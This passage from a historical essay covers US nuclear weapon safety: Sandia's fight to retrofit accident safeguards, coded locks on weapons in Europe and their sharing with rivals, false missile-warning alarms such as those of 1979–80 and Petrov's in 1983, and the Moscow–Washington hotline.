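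Stevens describes the response as mostly delaying tactics, in the form of demands for detailed studies. The largest study, a joint review of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976, also postponed a decision, but Stevens calls its technical analysis remarkable and credits Spray and a colleague with the common rating system it used.

Spray had meanwhile begun showing visitors his charred and crushed components, in what people called the burned-board briefing. Graves attended an early briefing with Don Cotter, a former Sandia manager who now held Walske's old post at the Pentagon. Stevens writes that they reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". According to Schlosser, Cotter's view was "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Yet Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Dick Brodie, soon made insensitive high explosive mandatory for the only new weapon then in development.

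By mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, and by 1990 more than 5,000 had attended. Only about 800 of the first 2,200 came from outside Sandia, so the briefings put less pressure on Washington than the totals suggest. They may have had more influence within Sandia, on the engineers who would design the next weapons.

Peurifoy had real power over new weapons. According to Schlosser, he refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead that lacked the safety features, and none could enter the stockpile without his signature. By Peurifoy's account, the first bomb with enhanced nuclear detonation safety entered service in 1976, and the first that also had insensitive explosive followed in 1979.

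Progress on the old weapons was much slower. The Pentagon agreed in 1979 to schedule some retrofits, provided they did not take money from new weapons. Work on the Mark 28, the Air Force's most widely used bomb, began in 1984, stopped a year later for lack of money and resumed in 1988.

### One week in September 1980

On 15 September 1980, an engine fire broke out on a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to Prairie Public's *Nuclear Disaster, Almost* (2023), the plane was carrying eight nuclear missiles and four hydrogen bombs. The fire burned for hours in a strong wind while fire crews hosed the bomb bay as its paint bubbled. The crews called Strategic Air Command and Boeing, the plane's manufacturer, but nobody knew what to do.

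The wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the explosive in the warheads would have detonated if the fire had reached them, and that the result could have been "probably worse than Chernobyl". The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster* (1991) reported that Peurifoy confirmed the outline of this testimony. Air Force and Defense Department officials played down the danger and told the newspaper that crews would have fought the fire more aggressively if the wind had been different.

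Batzel's comparison was mainly about plutonium, which a large fire could have spread over a wide area. Sandia held that nobody could reliably estimate the separate chance of a nuclear explosion for the weapons on this plane, which did not meet Walske's standard.

Three days later, at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a maintenance worker dropped a heavy socket that punctured the missile's fuel tank. Early on 19 September the leaking fuel exploded and threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. One airman died and 21 other people were injured. Recovery teams found the warhead intact, either because its older safety devices were good enough or because the blast did not expose them to conditions that would have made them fail.

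### How the SRAM-A came off alert

The missiles aboard the Grand Forks bomber were SRAM-As, short-range attack missiles whose warheads lacked the new safety features. They were still on alert in 1988, when the Energy Department asked a panel under Gordon Moe to review how it managed weapon safety. Moe began as a Sandia engineer and later advised the Nixon and Ford White Houses. His panel found that attention to safety had "waned" and used the SRAM-A as its main example. The panel was not wholly independent of the campaign, because Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens, by then retired from Sandia, drafted topics for it to discuss.

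Moe briefed officials around Washington without success. The problem reached the cabinet through Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who stopped at Sandia for half a day of briefings on 26 April 1989 while in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague. Peurifoy showed him a picture of the Grand Forks fire. Glenn asked whether the energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Peurifoy said no, and Glenn, who was about to travel with Watkins, offered to raise it. Moe soon briefed Watkins in person, and Watkins took the matter to Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, but the immediate result was only another study.

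The dispute became public on 23 May 1990, when the *Washington Post* reported on safety problems in several weapons. The same day, the directors of Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore told a Senate committee that the SRAM-A should be removed from bombers on alert. One of them, Sandia president Al Narath, had opposed the retrofit in 1974. Their request appeared to surprise both departments, according to a *Post* report carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that John Nuckolls, Livermore's director, put the odds of an accident with the missile at much less than 1 in 100. Energy officials insisted that all the weapons were safe, but one of them conceded that the missile would probably be taken off alert.

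Cheney at first rejected the *Post*'s description of certain nuclear artillery shells as defective and said that they had never endangered American bases in Europe, according to Stars and Stripes' *Bases weren't threatened by artillery shells, Cheney says* (1990). In June, however, he ordered the SRAM-A off the alert bombers while experts finished studying it. The Pentagon had insisted that the study produce numerical estimates, which Sandia's allies thought meaningless for hardware that behaved unpredictably. In July, the study nevertheless supported their view that the missile was not safe enough. Cheney made the ban permanent in December.

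That month a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford, delivered its own review to Congress, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel was troubled that people had known about serious problems for at least a decade without attending to them. It wanted enhanced nuclear detonation safety in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every weapon carried by aircraft, and it saw "no technical reasons" for delay. It also recommended standing "red teams" to challenge each design and report directly to both cabinet secretaries if the designers ignored them.

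Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, graded the stockpile the following year, and *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) reprinted his grade sheet. Twelve of the 30 weapon types received a D, the lowest grade.

The services most readily accepted the recommendations that did not reduce weapon performance much. The Drell panel had questioned the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident submarines, because it had conventional explosive and sat close to rocket propellant that could detonate. A safer design would have been heavier or had a lower yield. The Navy kept the W88, which still has conventional explosive.

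### Why the old weapons stayed

The armed services had good reason to be wary when a laboratory offered to make a working weapon safer. In the 1960s Livermore had added a mechanical safety device to a submarine missile warhead, and Schlosser recounts that the device's faults left "almost zero confidence" that the warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to fix it, and the Navy had to replace every warhead.

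The accident record also seemed to support them. The Department of Defense list, compiled in the winter of 1980–81, has 32 accidents. None involved even a partial nuclear explosion, and all but one happened by the end of 1968. The drop in accidents followed the end of airborne alert, eight years before the first of the new designs entered service. The Drell panel itself praised the services' "extreme care and high professionalism". Officers told Moe on his rounds that fire precautions had improved since Grand Forks and that the remaining old weapons would soon be gone.

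Still, a good record depends on what counts as an accident. Schlosser warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that near misses can fall outside the official definition. The Grand Forks near miss did, because the weapons were not damaged. The official list has no accidents since 1980, so no listed accident has tested the new safety system. The evidence that the system works comes from laboratory tests and engineering analysis.

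Since 1974 there had been an argument for saving the money because the old weapons would soon be replaced. It sounded sensible that year, but replacement programmes slip, and some never finish. The missile meant to succeed the SRAM-A never entered service. The House Armed Services Committee report notes that many weapons below current safety standards had stayed in the stockpile because planners expected new ones.

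Cost mattered too. Schlosser cites an official estimate of $360 million to retrofit the two most common Air Force bombs, and the services preferred to spend such money on new weapons. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because Fowler had also proposed keeping the worst weapons off alert until somebody fixed them, which would have cost very little. Cheney did essentially this with the SRAM-A more than fifteen years later. The main drawback was that fewer weapons would have been immediately available in a Soviet attack.

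Readiness was a weaker argument against restricting weapons than it seemed. The 1959 laboratory survey, quoted by the National Security Archive, had warned that an accidental detonation could provoke public and diplomatic reactions "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". One bad accident might have taken far more weapons out of service than Fowler wanted to restrict. But a commander would notice immediately if a missile came off alert, whereas the accident might never happen.

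Pride made compromise harder. Sandia's managers did not want to admit that their old designs were flawed, and the services did not like hints that their crews made mistakes. Some Sandia engineers had added to the services' irritation years earlier by calling one device a "goofproofer". According to the National Security Archive, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

Secrecy kept the evidence from people who could have used it. Peurifoy said he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the reports, and Schlosser writes that in the mid-1970s the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about new ones. Most members of Congress and the public knew even less, so officials faced no political consequences for waiting.

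The division of responsibility was probably the most important cause of the delay, because it turned all these objections into a stalemate. The services decided what they needed from a weapon, while the AEC and its successors paid for the warhead. Sandia could not change a weapon that the Air Force already held. Only the two cabinet secretaries could settle the dispute, and for fifteen years their subordinates kept it from reaching them.

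New evidence therefore does not explain the timing of the breakthrough. Sandia had its burned boards by 1975, and the Grand Forks fire happened in 1980. The difference in 1989 was that Senator Glenn took the problem to a cabinet secretary with the standing to press the Pentagon, and the press then made inaction embarrassing. The end of the Cold War also made it much easier to act. Glenn's visit came before the Berlin Wall fell and Cheney's order came seven months after, so the effects of domestic and international politics are hard to separate.

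The campaign's final push in 1990 probably took the SRAM-A off alert about fifteen months earlier than would otherwise have happened, since President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert in September 1991. The United States then retired many of its other old weapons. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, these retirements had helped resolve most of the Drell panel's concerns by 1995.

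### Was Peurifoy decisive?

Spray said decades later that without Peurifoy "nothing would have happened", and Moe said much the same. Fowler called Peurifoy's persistence the major factor in avoiding a disaster. All three were his friends or allies, and much of the written record comes from Stevens, who worked beside him. His opponents left far less testimony, and many of the documents that might show their reasoning are still secret.

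Even sympathetic accounts of Bob Peurifoy show that the work did not begin with him. In the mid-1960s, Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California branch, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". Cotter, then still a Sandia manager, had it withdrawn and told Brumleve to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, but his department manager, who Stevens reports was Peurifoy, judged that the evidence still did not support the conclusions and declined to approve publication.

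Another Sandia executive, Jack Howard, circulated the paper anyway. In February 1968 he called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was Sandia's first, and Brumleve took part. Howard then set up the department where Stevens and Spray developed the new approach, five years before Peurifoy took charge of weapon development. Peurifoy had contributed to the thinking by starting a long exchange of essays on weapon safety with Carl Carlson in 1966 and by proposing safety switches that would respond only to unique signals.

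He deserves the most credit for the new weapons. Sandia might have adopted the safety system eventually without him, but from the mid-1970s he refused to sign off without it, while the laboratory was designing the bombs and warheads that would replace most of those in Fowler's letter. The fight over the SRAM-A made him better known, but it probably removed less risk, because the bombers came off alert soon afterward anyway.

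## Did locks on weapons prevent unauthorised use?

Strong links and weak links protect a warhead against accidents but do little to stop somebody who wants to fire it and knows how. The danger of unauthorised use was growing around 1960, because the United States was placing sealed-pit weapons across Western Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that allied crews operated.

No nuclear weapon has been used without authorisation, including in the years before coded locks existed, and no lock is publicly known to have stopped an attempt. The argument for locks therefore depends mostly on what they could do, how many weapons had them and who knew the codes.

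### American bombs on allied runways

The president had no power to give nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime. Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, explained in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that a transfer would require a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses of Congress. So the allies operated the aircraft and missiles, while Americans kept custody of the warheads until a president released them. This arrangement made sense for a warhead in a bunker, but much less for a bomb already loaded on an allied plane that was supposed to take off within minutes.

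In late 1960 five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected more than 15 weapon sites in eight countries. Chet Holifield, who led the trip, sent their findings to Kennedy in a letter less than four weeks after the inauguration. He called the custody system "fictional" and drew particular attention to the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went along as a consultant, later recalled allied planes loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier.

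Holifield spoke more bluntly at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), describing "token custody" and worrying about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt". One base had depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. He was particularly worried about France, where gunmen had just hit Charles de Gaulle's car with bullets and nobody knew who would succeed de Gaulle if he died.

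The weapons laboratories were worried about American crews too. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) considered that a crew might fire because of faulty local intelligence or because it mistook a nearby nuclear accident for an attack. It also considered enemy sabotage, a psychotic individual and the seizure of weapons based with allied forces.

### Codes, second people and screening

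A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authority. A strong link distinguishes a deliberate human signal from a short circuit, but doesn't check whether the person sending the signal has permission.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things such a lock might do in a memo included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). From easiest to hardest, they were stopping one deranged person, satisfying the law on American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a war, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign government that had seized it. Wiesner thought the hardware then available would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter troops, but he did not think it could make a seized weapon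 useless.

General Taylor's *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) described two projects. Sandia's fairly simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles was nearly ready, but it would delay a capable intruder by only two to four hours. Livermore's project aimed to protect weapons against tampering and theft as well, but it would take several more years and would not work on existing weapons. A few hours' delay is useful if loyal troops can arrive in that time, but much less useful if the intruder is the host country's army.

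The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon. It needs no new hardware and is a good precaution against one unstable or disloyal person. It fails if both people agree to break it, or once the pilot of a single-seat fighter takes off. Sandia suggested that a coded lock might restore the rule's intent in the fighter, because somebody else would have to supply the code. Strategic Air Command applied the same idea to its bombers with a separate cockpit switch, which, according to the National Security Archive, required a second crew member to confirm that the bomb's release was intentional.

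Personnel screening was meant to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. On its 1960 trip, the committee had found the screening inadequate. By September 1962, inspectors reported that the American custodians were being chosen more carefully, with checks on their background and emotional stability. The screening grew into a formal human reliability programme, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973) includes data on it. However, the number of people a programme removes does not show how many dangerous people it missed. Sandia considered human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety.

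### Kennedy's order of June 1962

During the 1960 inspection, Agnew had proposed an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. A member of the AEC was on the same trip, and the laboratories started work soon afterwards.

According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Kennedy had decided to resume shipments by 1 May 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

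Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million and finish in June 1963. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters, and would cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). The Jupiters were the most urgent case, but they were removed by the end of April 1963, after the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, which solved that part of the problem more completely than locks could have.

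General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but objected to rushing them onto weapons that only Americans handled. He told the committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that if the headquarters holding the codes were destroyed, American troops might be left with weapons they could not use. Holifield welcomed the objection. His committee had called for the locks but thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships. Officials in the executive branch wanted to treat American and allied weapons alike because locking only the allies' weapons would have been diplomatically awkward.

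Wiesner answered the objection that locks would reduce readiness by pointing out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, the code could go to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness of 1962. It would also restore much of the risk, because a lock does little to stop mutineers who have the code.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme ahead of most other defence work in March 1963. Holifield's letter had led to a presidential order in 16 months, whereas Fowler's 1974 letter about accident safety took more than 15 years to lead to a comparable order from Cheney.

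The main reason is probably that the locks protected the president's own authority. Subordinates could study a short circuit in an old bomb for years as a technical matter, but only the president could settle the legal and diplomatic problem of an allied colonel with an American hydrogen bomb, and Congress was watching. Kennedy could also withhold the additional weapons in Europe that the services and the allies wanted. He funded the locks with extra money for the AEC, so nobody had to give up a new missile. Peurifoy had none of these advantages. Unlike a retrofit, the locks also offered the services a compromise, because commanders could still argue over who held the codes after the hardware was in place.

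### Where the locks came late

This speed did not last. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap for some bombs.

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, the Air Force's new long-range missile based in the United States. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Department of Defense, August 1963) postponed a decision until a feasibility study was complete. What happened next is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set every code to eight zeros so that they would not slow a launch. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, repeated this and added that the locks became active only in 1977, nearly 20 years after they were installed.

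That last detail cannot be right, since the decision was still pending in 1963, 14 years before 1977. Elliott also noticed that an eight-digit code does not match any of the lock types that published sources usually describe. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair had first-hand knowledge of the launch crews, but the public record does not settle the point. Whether the code was secret matters more than which digits it used, because if every launch crew knew the code, no number would have worked as a check on them.

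The Navy resisted locks longest. For many years it preferred a removable part that a ship's commander kept until it was time to fire, which protected the weapon from everyone except the commander. This method was too slow for submarine missiles. Requiring a code from headquarters could also prevent retaliation, because submarines are hard to reach by radio and the headquarters might be destroyed. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together, and ballistic missile submarines had no externally held code until the late 1990s.

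Those procedures had at least one serious gap. The National Security Archive, drawing on Stevens, describes a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile which found that a crew member with the right knowledge could cause an unauthorised launch. The Navy proposed a fix, but Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought it inadequate. Walske backed him, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes across the fleet. An outside reviewer found the gap before anyone is known to have used it, which is better evidence for independent review than for trusting the crew.

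As Elliott points out, deciding who holds the codes involves a trade-off. If only one headquarters has them, an enemy can disable the whole force by destroying that headquarters. The further down the chain of command the codes go, the more people can misuse them. Sandia had similarly warned in 1961 that a badly designed control system might let an enemy switch off American weapons.

### Safer weapons, and more of them

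Adoption of the locks went well in Europe and poorly at sea, but the evidence from real events is less encouraging. In 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus and came close to war with Greece, the kind of crisis that had worried Holifield. Rather than rely on the locks alone, American officials had US bombs taken off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and put in storage.

Locks may also have increased the number of weapons at risk. Kennedy resumed sending weapons to allies once the locks were on their way, and by 1971 there were more than 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe. He might have given in to the allies anyway, so the locks may not have caused all of the increase. But Sandia had openly argued that more safety "may make a higher degree of readiness tenable". If each lock halved the chance of a weapon being misused but the number of weapons at risk doubled, the total risk would be unchanged.

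I still think the locks were a real improvement, at least against a lone individual or small group. Without them, whoever held an alert weapon in Europe had nearly everything needed to use it.

### Sharing locks with rivals

A stolen or misused Soviet weapon would have been as dangerous to Americans as one of their own. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases to find out why the United States helped some nuclear rivals control their weapons and not others.

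| Country and period | What the United States shared | Earlier contact between weapon scientists | Does the non-proliferation treaty restrict help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Very little | No, the treaty did not exist yet |
| China, 1990–99 | No complex locks | Visits from 1978, at first mainly on basic science and energy | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Simpler security help, no complex locks | Very little | Arguably yes |
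| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced safety and security methods | Several years of joint work | No |

Ding's explanation starts with the technology. The locks of the early 1960s were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own once they had the idea, without needing a blueprint. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described that idea in a public speech in December 1962.

Later locks were part of the weapon's electronics. Building one takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and cannot easily write down. To share it, engineers must discuss how a lock fits a particular warhead. The side giving help may reveal its own designs, and the side receiving it may reveal weaknesses or suspect that the lock contains a hidden off switch. Ding argues that governments take those risks only when their scientists already trust each other.

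American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and laboratory directors exchanged visits in 1992. In 1994 the American and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let specialists work together on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

China is harder for Ding's theory to explain. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes contacts that began well before 1990. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in much of this work and strongly favours it, so he is not a neutral witness. In his account, a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978, and in 1980 Agnew, by then in private industry, gave a talk at Fudan University in Shanghai. His hosts invited him back, and he agreed on condition that he could see China's nuclear test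 site, which he became the first Westerner to visit. Agnew, who had proposed locks for American weapons, therefore also made some of the first connections with China's weapon scientists. If years of acquaintance were enough, China should have been a good candidate. Ding can reply that talks about accelerators and geothermal energy do not build the particular trust needed to discuss warheads, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test.

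Politics explains part of the pattern too. In the 1990s American officials feared that Russia would lose control of its weapons, and the United States was already paying to secure them through the Nunn-Lugar programme. China had a much smaller arsenal and no comparable collapse, and by 1999 American politicians were accusing it of stealing warhead secrets. Politics also affected contacts between the laboratories, since scientists needed their governments' permission to visit weapon sites. But friendly relations cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis.

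The legal explanation for refusing help is strongest in Pakistan's case. The non-proliferation treaty forbids the recognised nuclear states to help others make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear state, though lawyers can dispute whether a lock counts as such help. The same clause did not bar American assistance with Chinese weapons, so it cannot explain the refusal to help China. American secrecy rules applied to all four countries, but the government found a way to work within them for Russia.

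Some officials also worried that locks would make a rival comfortable keeping its weapons assembled and spread out. This was a serious argument about Pakistan, which reportedly stored its warheads in pieces, and Kennedy's decisions in Europe support it. The argument is weaker for Russia, whose weapons were already assembled and widely deployed.

With four cases and at least four explanations, nobody can cleanly separate the causes. Ding's argument is most convincing on why an idea is easier to share than a modern device, and less so on whether trust or politics came first. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson about expert contacts for AI. Such contacts with China are now limited. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has derailed official talks on the subject, though experts from the two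 countries met near Beijing in July 2026.

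## Did hotlines and lower alert make mistaken war less likely?

Coded locks, which can stop an officer from launching without an order, can't stop a president from ordering a launch in response to a warning system's false report of an attack.

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast needed much less. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Officers compare the two sets of data. If they believe the attack is real, they alert the president, who must decide within minutes whether to fire the country's own land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Strategists call this option launch on warning, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are fired.

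An intervention can break this chain by preventing the false signal, helping officers recognise it as false, letting leaders check with the other side, or making the weapons slower to launch.

### Cuba, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes messages that took many hours to pass through diplomatic channels, and contradictory letters from Khrushchev that left Kennedy's advisers guessing at Moscow's intentions. Khrushchev broadcast one reply on Radio Moscow because that was faster.

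Communications with submarines were worse. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

On the night of 27 October, the submarine B-59 surfaced with exhausted batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In a 1997 talk published by the National Security Archive, he described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to dive urgently and ready the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the tower,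 saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

American deck logs confirm the chase, but the only evidence for the torpedo order is recollections published more than 30 years later. Arkhipov avoided the subject in his talk, and Ketov was not aboard. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, gave a different version in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. In his version, Savitsky loses his temper while the submarine is still submerged, then calms down after consulting Arkhipov and a political officer. Neither Ketov's account nor Orlov's includes the vote described in popular retellings, in which Arkhipov is the only one of three officers to refuse. In both accounts, a captain with a nuclear torpedo came close to using it by mistake.

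### Four alarms in eight months

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the best record of how often warning systems go wrong. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the last level, which includes the president.

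| Date | What set off the alarm | What could prevent or catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile | Comparison with satellite data |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data got into the live warning computers | A separate test facility |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in training, and one seemed to threaten North America | Advance notice of launches |
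| 3 June 1980 | A chip failed in communications equipment | Automatic checks on outgoing messages |

The November alarm was the most convincing. Screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning centre, launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After about six minutes, officers found that the satellites had detected nothing.

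According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw nothing. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. But the number of missiles displayed varied between command posts in no sensible pattern, and the sensors had detected no launch. Within minutes, staff at all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Engineers reproduced the fault on 6 June,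 and SAC's crews started their engines again.

The investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had turned some of the zeros into 2s.

In the most famous story from these months, an aide phones Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski means to call Carter, the aide rings again to say it is a false alarm. The story comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later a CIA director, who dated it to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits much better, because the November alarm happened in daytime and the June fault turned zeros into 2s, which would produce a number like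 2,200. The details still depend on what Brzezinski told Gates.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had come nowhere near causing a war, because people had judged the data correctly and every irreversible step needed senior approval. Bowsher (1985), the head of Congress's audit office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan objects that the same alarms might have ended differently during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

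Four serious alarms in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. At that rate, fewer than about 1 in 2,700 such alarms could end in a mistaken launch if the yearly risk is to stay below 1 in 1,000. Officers judged all four alarms correctly in 1979 and 1980, but four correct judgments in peacetime can't establish a failure rate that low.

The repairs were sensible. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added automatic error checks, and installed a display that showed its staff, for the first time, what they were sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting crews. A separate test site kept simulations away from the live system. Bowsher put the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million.

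He also reported that false events had not stopped, and that replacement computers due in 1987 would not arrive before 1992. But according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, the failures after 1980 did not trigger alert measures. This is fairly good evidence that the repairs worked, since they were meant to stop errors from spreading, but the evidence is weakened because much of the later record is secret.

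### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after its air force shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that he thought a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

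Petrov had no launch button, though he is often described as the man who refused to press it. His job was to advise his superiors, who would also have waited for the radars. His judgment mattered because it kept a false report from reaching frightened leaders when tensions were high. But most of the detail comes from his own interviews, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

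On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alert ended within minutes, once the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to look commanding, so his announcement is poor evidence of how close he came to a decision.

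### What leaders did with the hotline

American officials received a proposal for a direct line in 1958, and the American and Soviet governments had both put forward drafts by mid-1962, but talks stalled until the Cuban crisis. They signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was a teletype, not the red telephone shown in films. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that officials feared a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslation.

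The hotline helps only when a leader wants to ask the other side a question or explain something to it. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to resolve the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995, which officers settled within minutes.

The hotline's best-documented use was during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Soviet Premier Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson used the line for its intended purpose, telling Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship so that nobody would mistake them for an intervention in the war.

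Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Simon and Simon judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, partly because its messages arrived before diplomats could supply context. They also point out that nobody used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good.

Later leaders used the hotline to apply pressure too. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a hotline message in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan, and Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send his toughest message as president after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

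By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic channels could match the hotline's speed. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) argues that leaders kept using it because a private message on this line invites the other side to trust it for the moment. The idea is plausible, but the paper tests it on two crises that ended well, so it can't show that the hotline was the reason they did.

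A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. Chinese officials did not take American calls in the first hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001. In 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls that year. By contrast, Indian and Pakistani commanders used their military hotline to agree on a ceasefire in May 2025. Specialists in the 2024 survey rated a crisis network first among six policies. That ranking seems reasonable if leaders want to avoid war and are willing to answer.

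### Rules for ships and notice of launches

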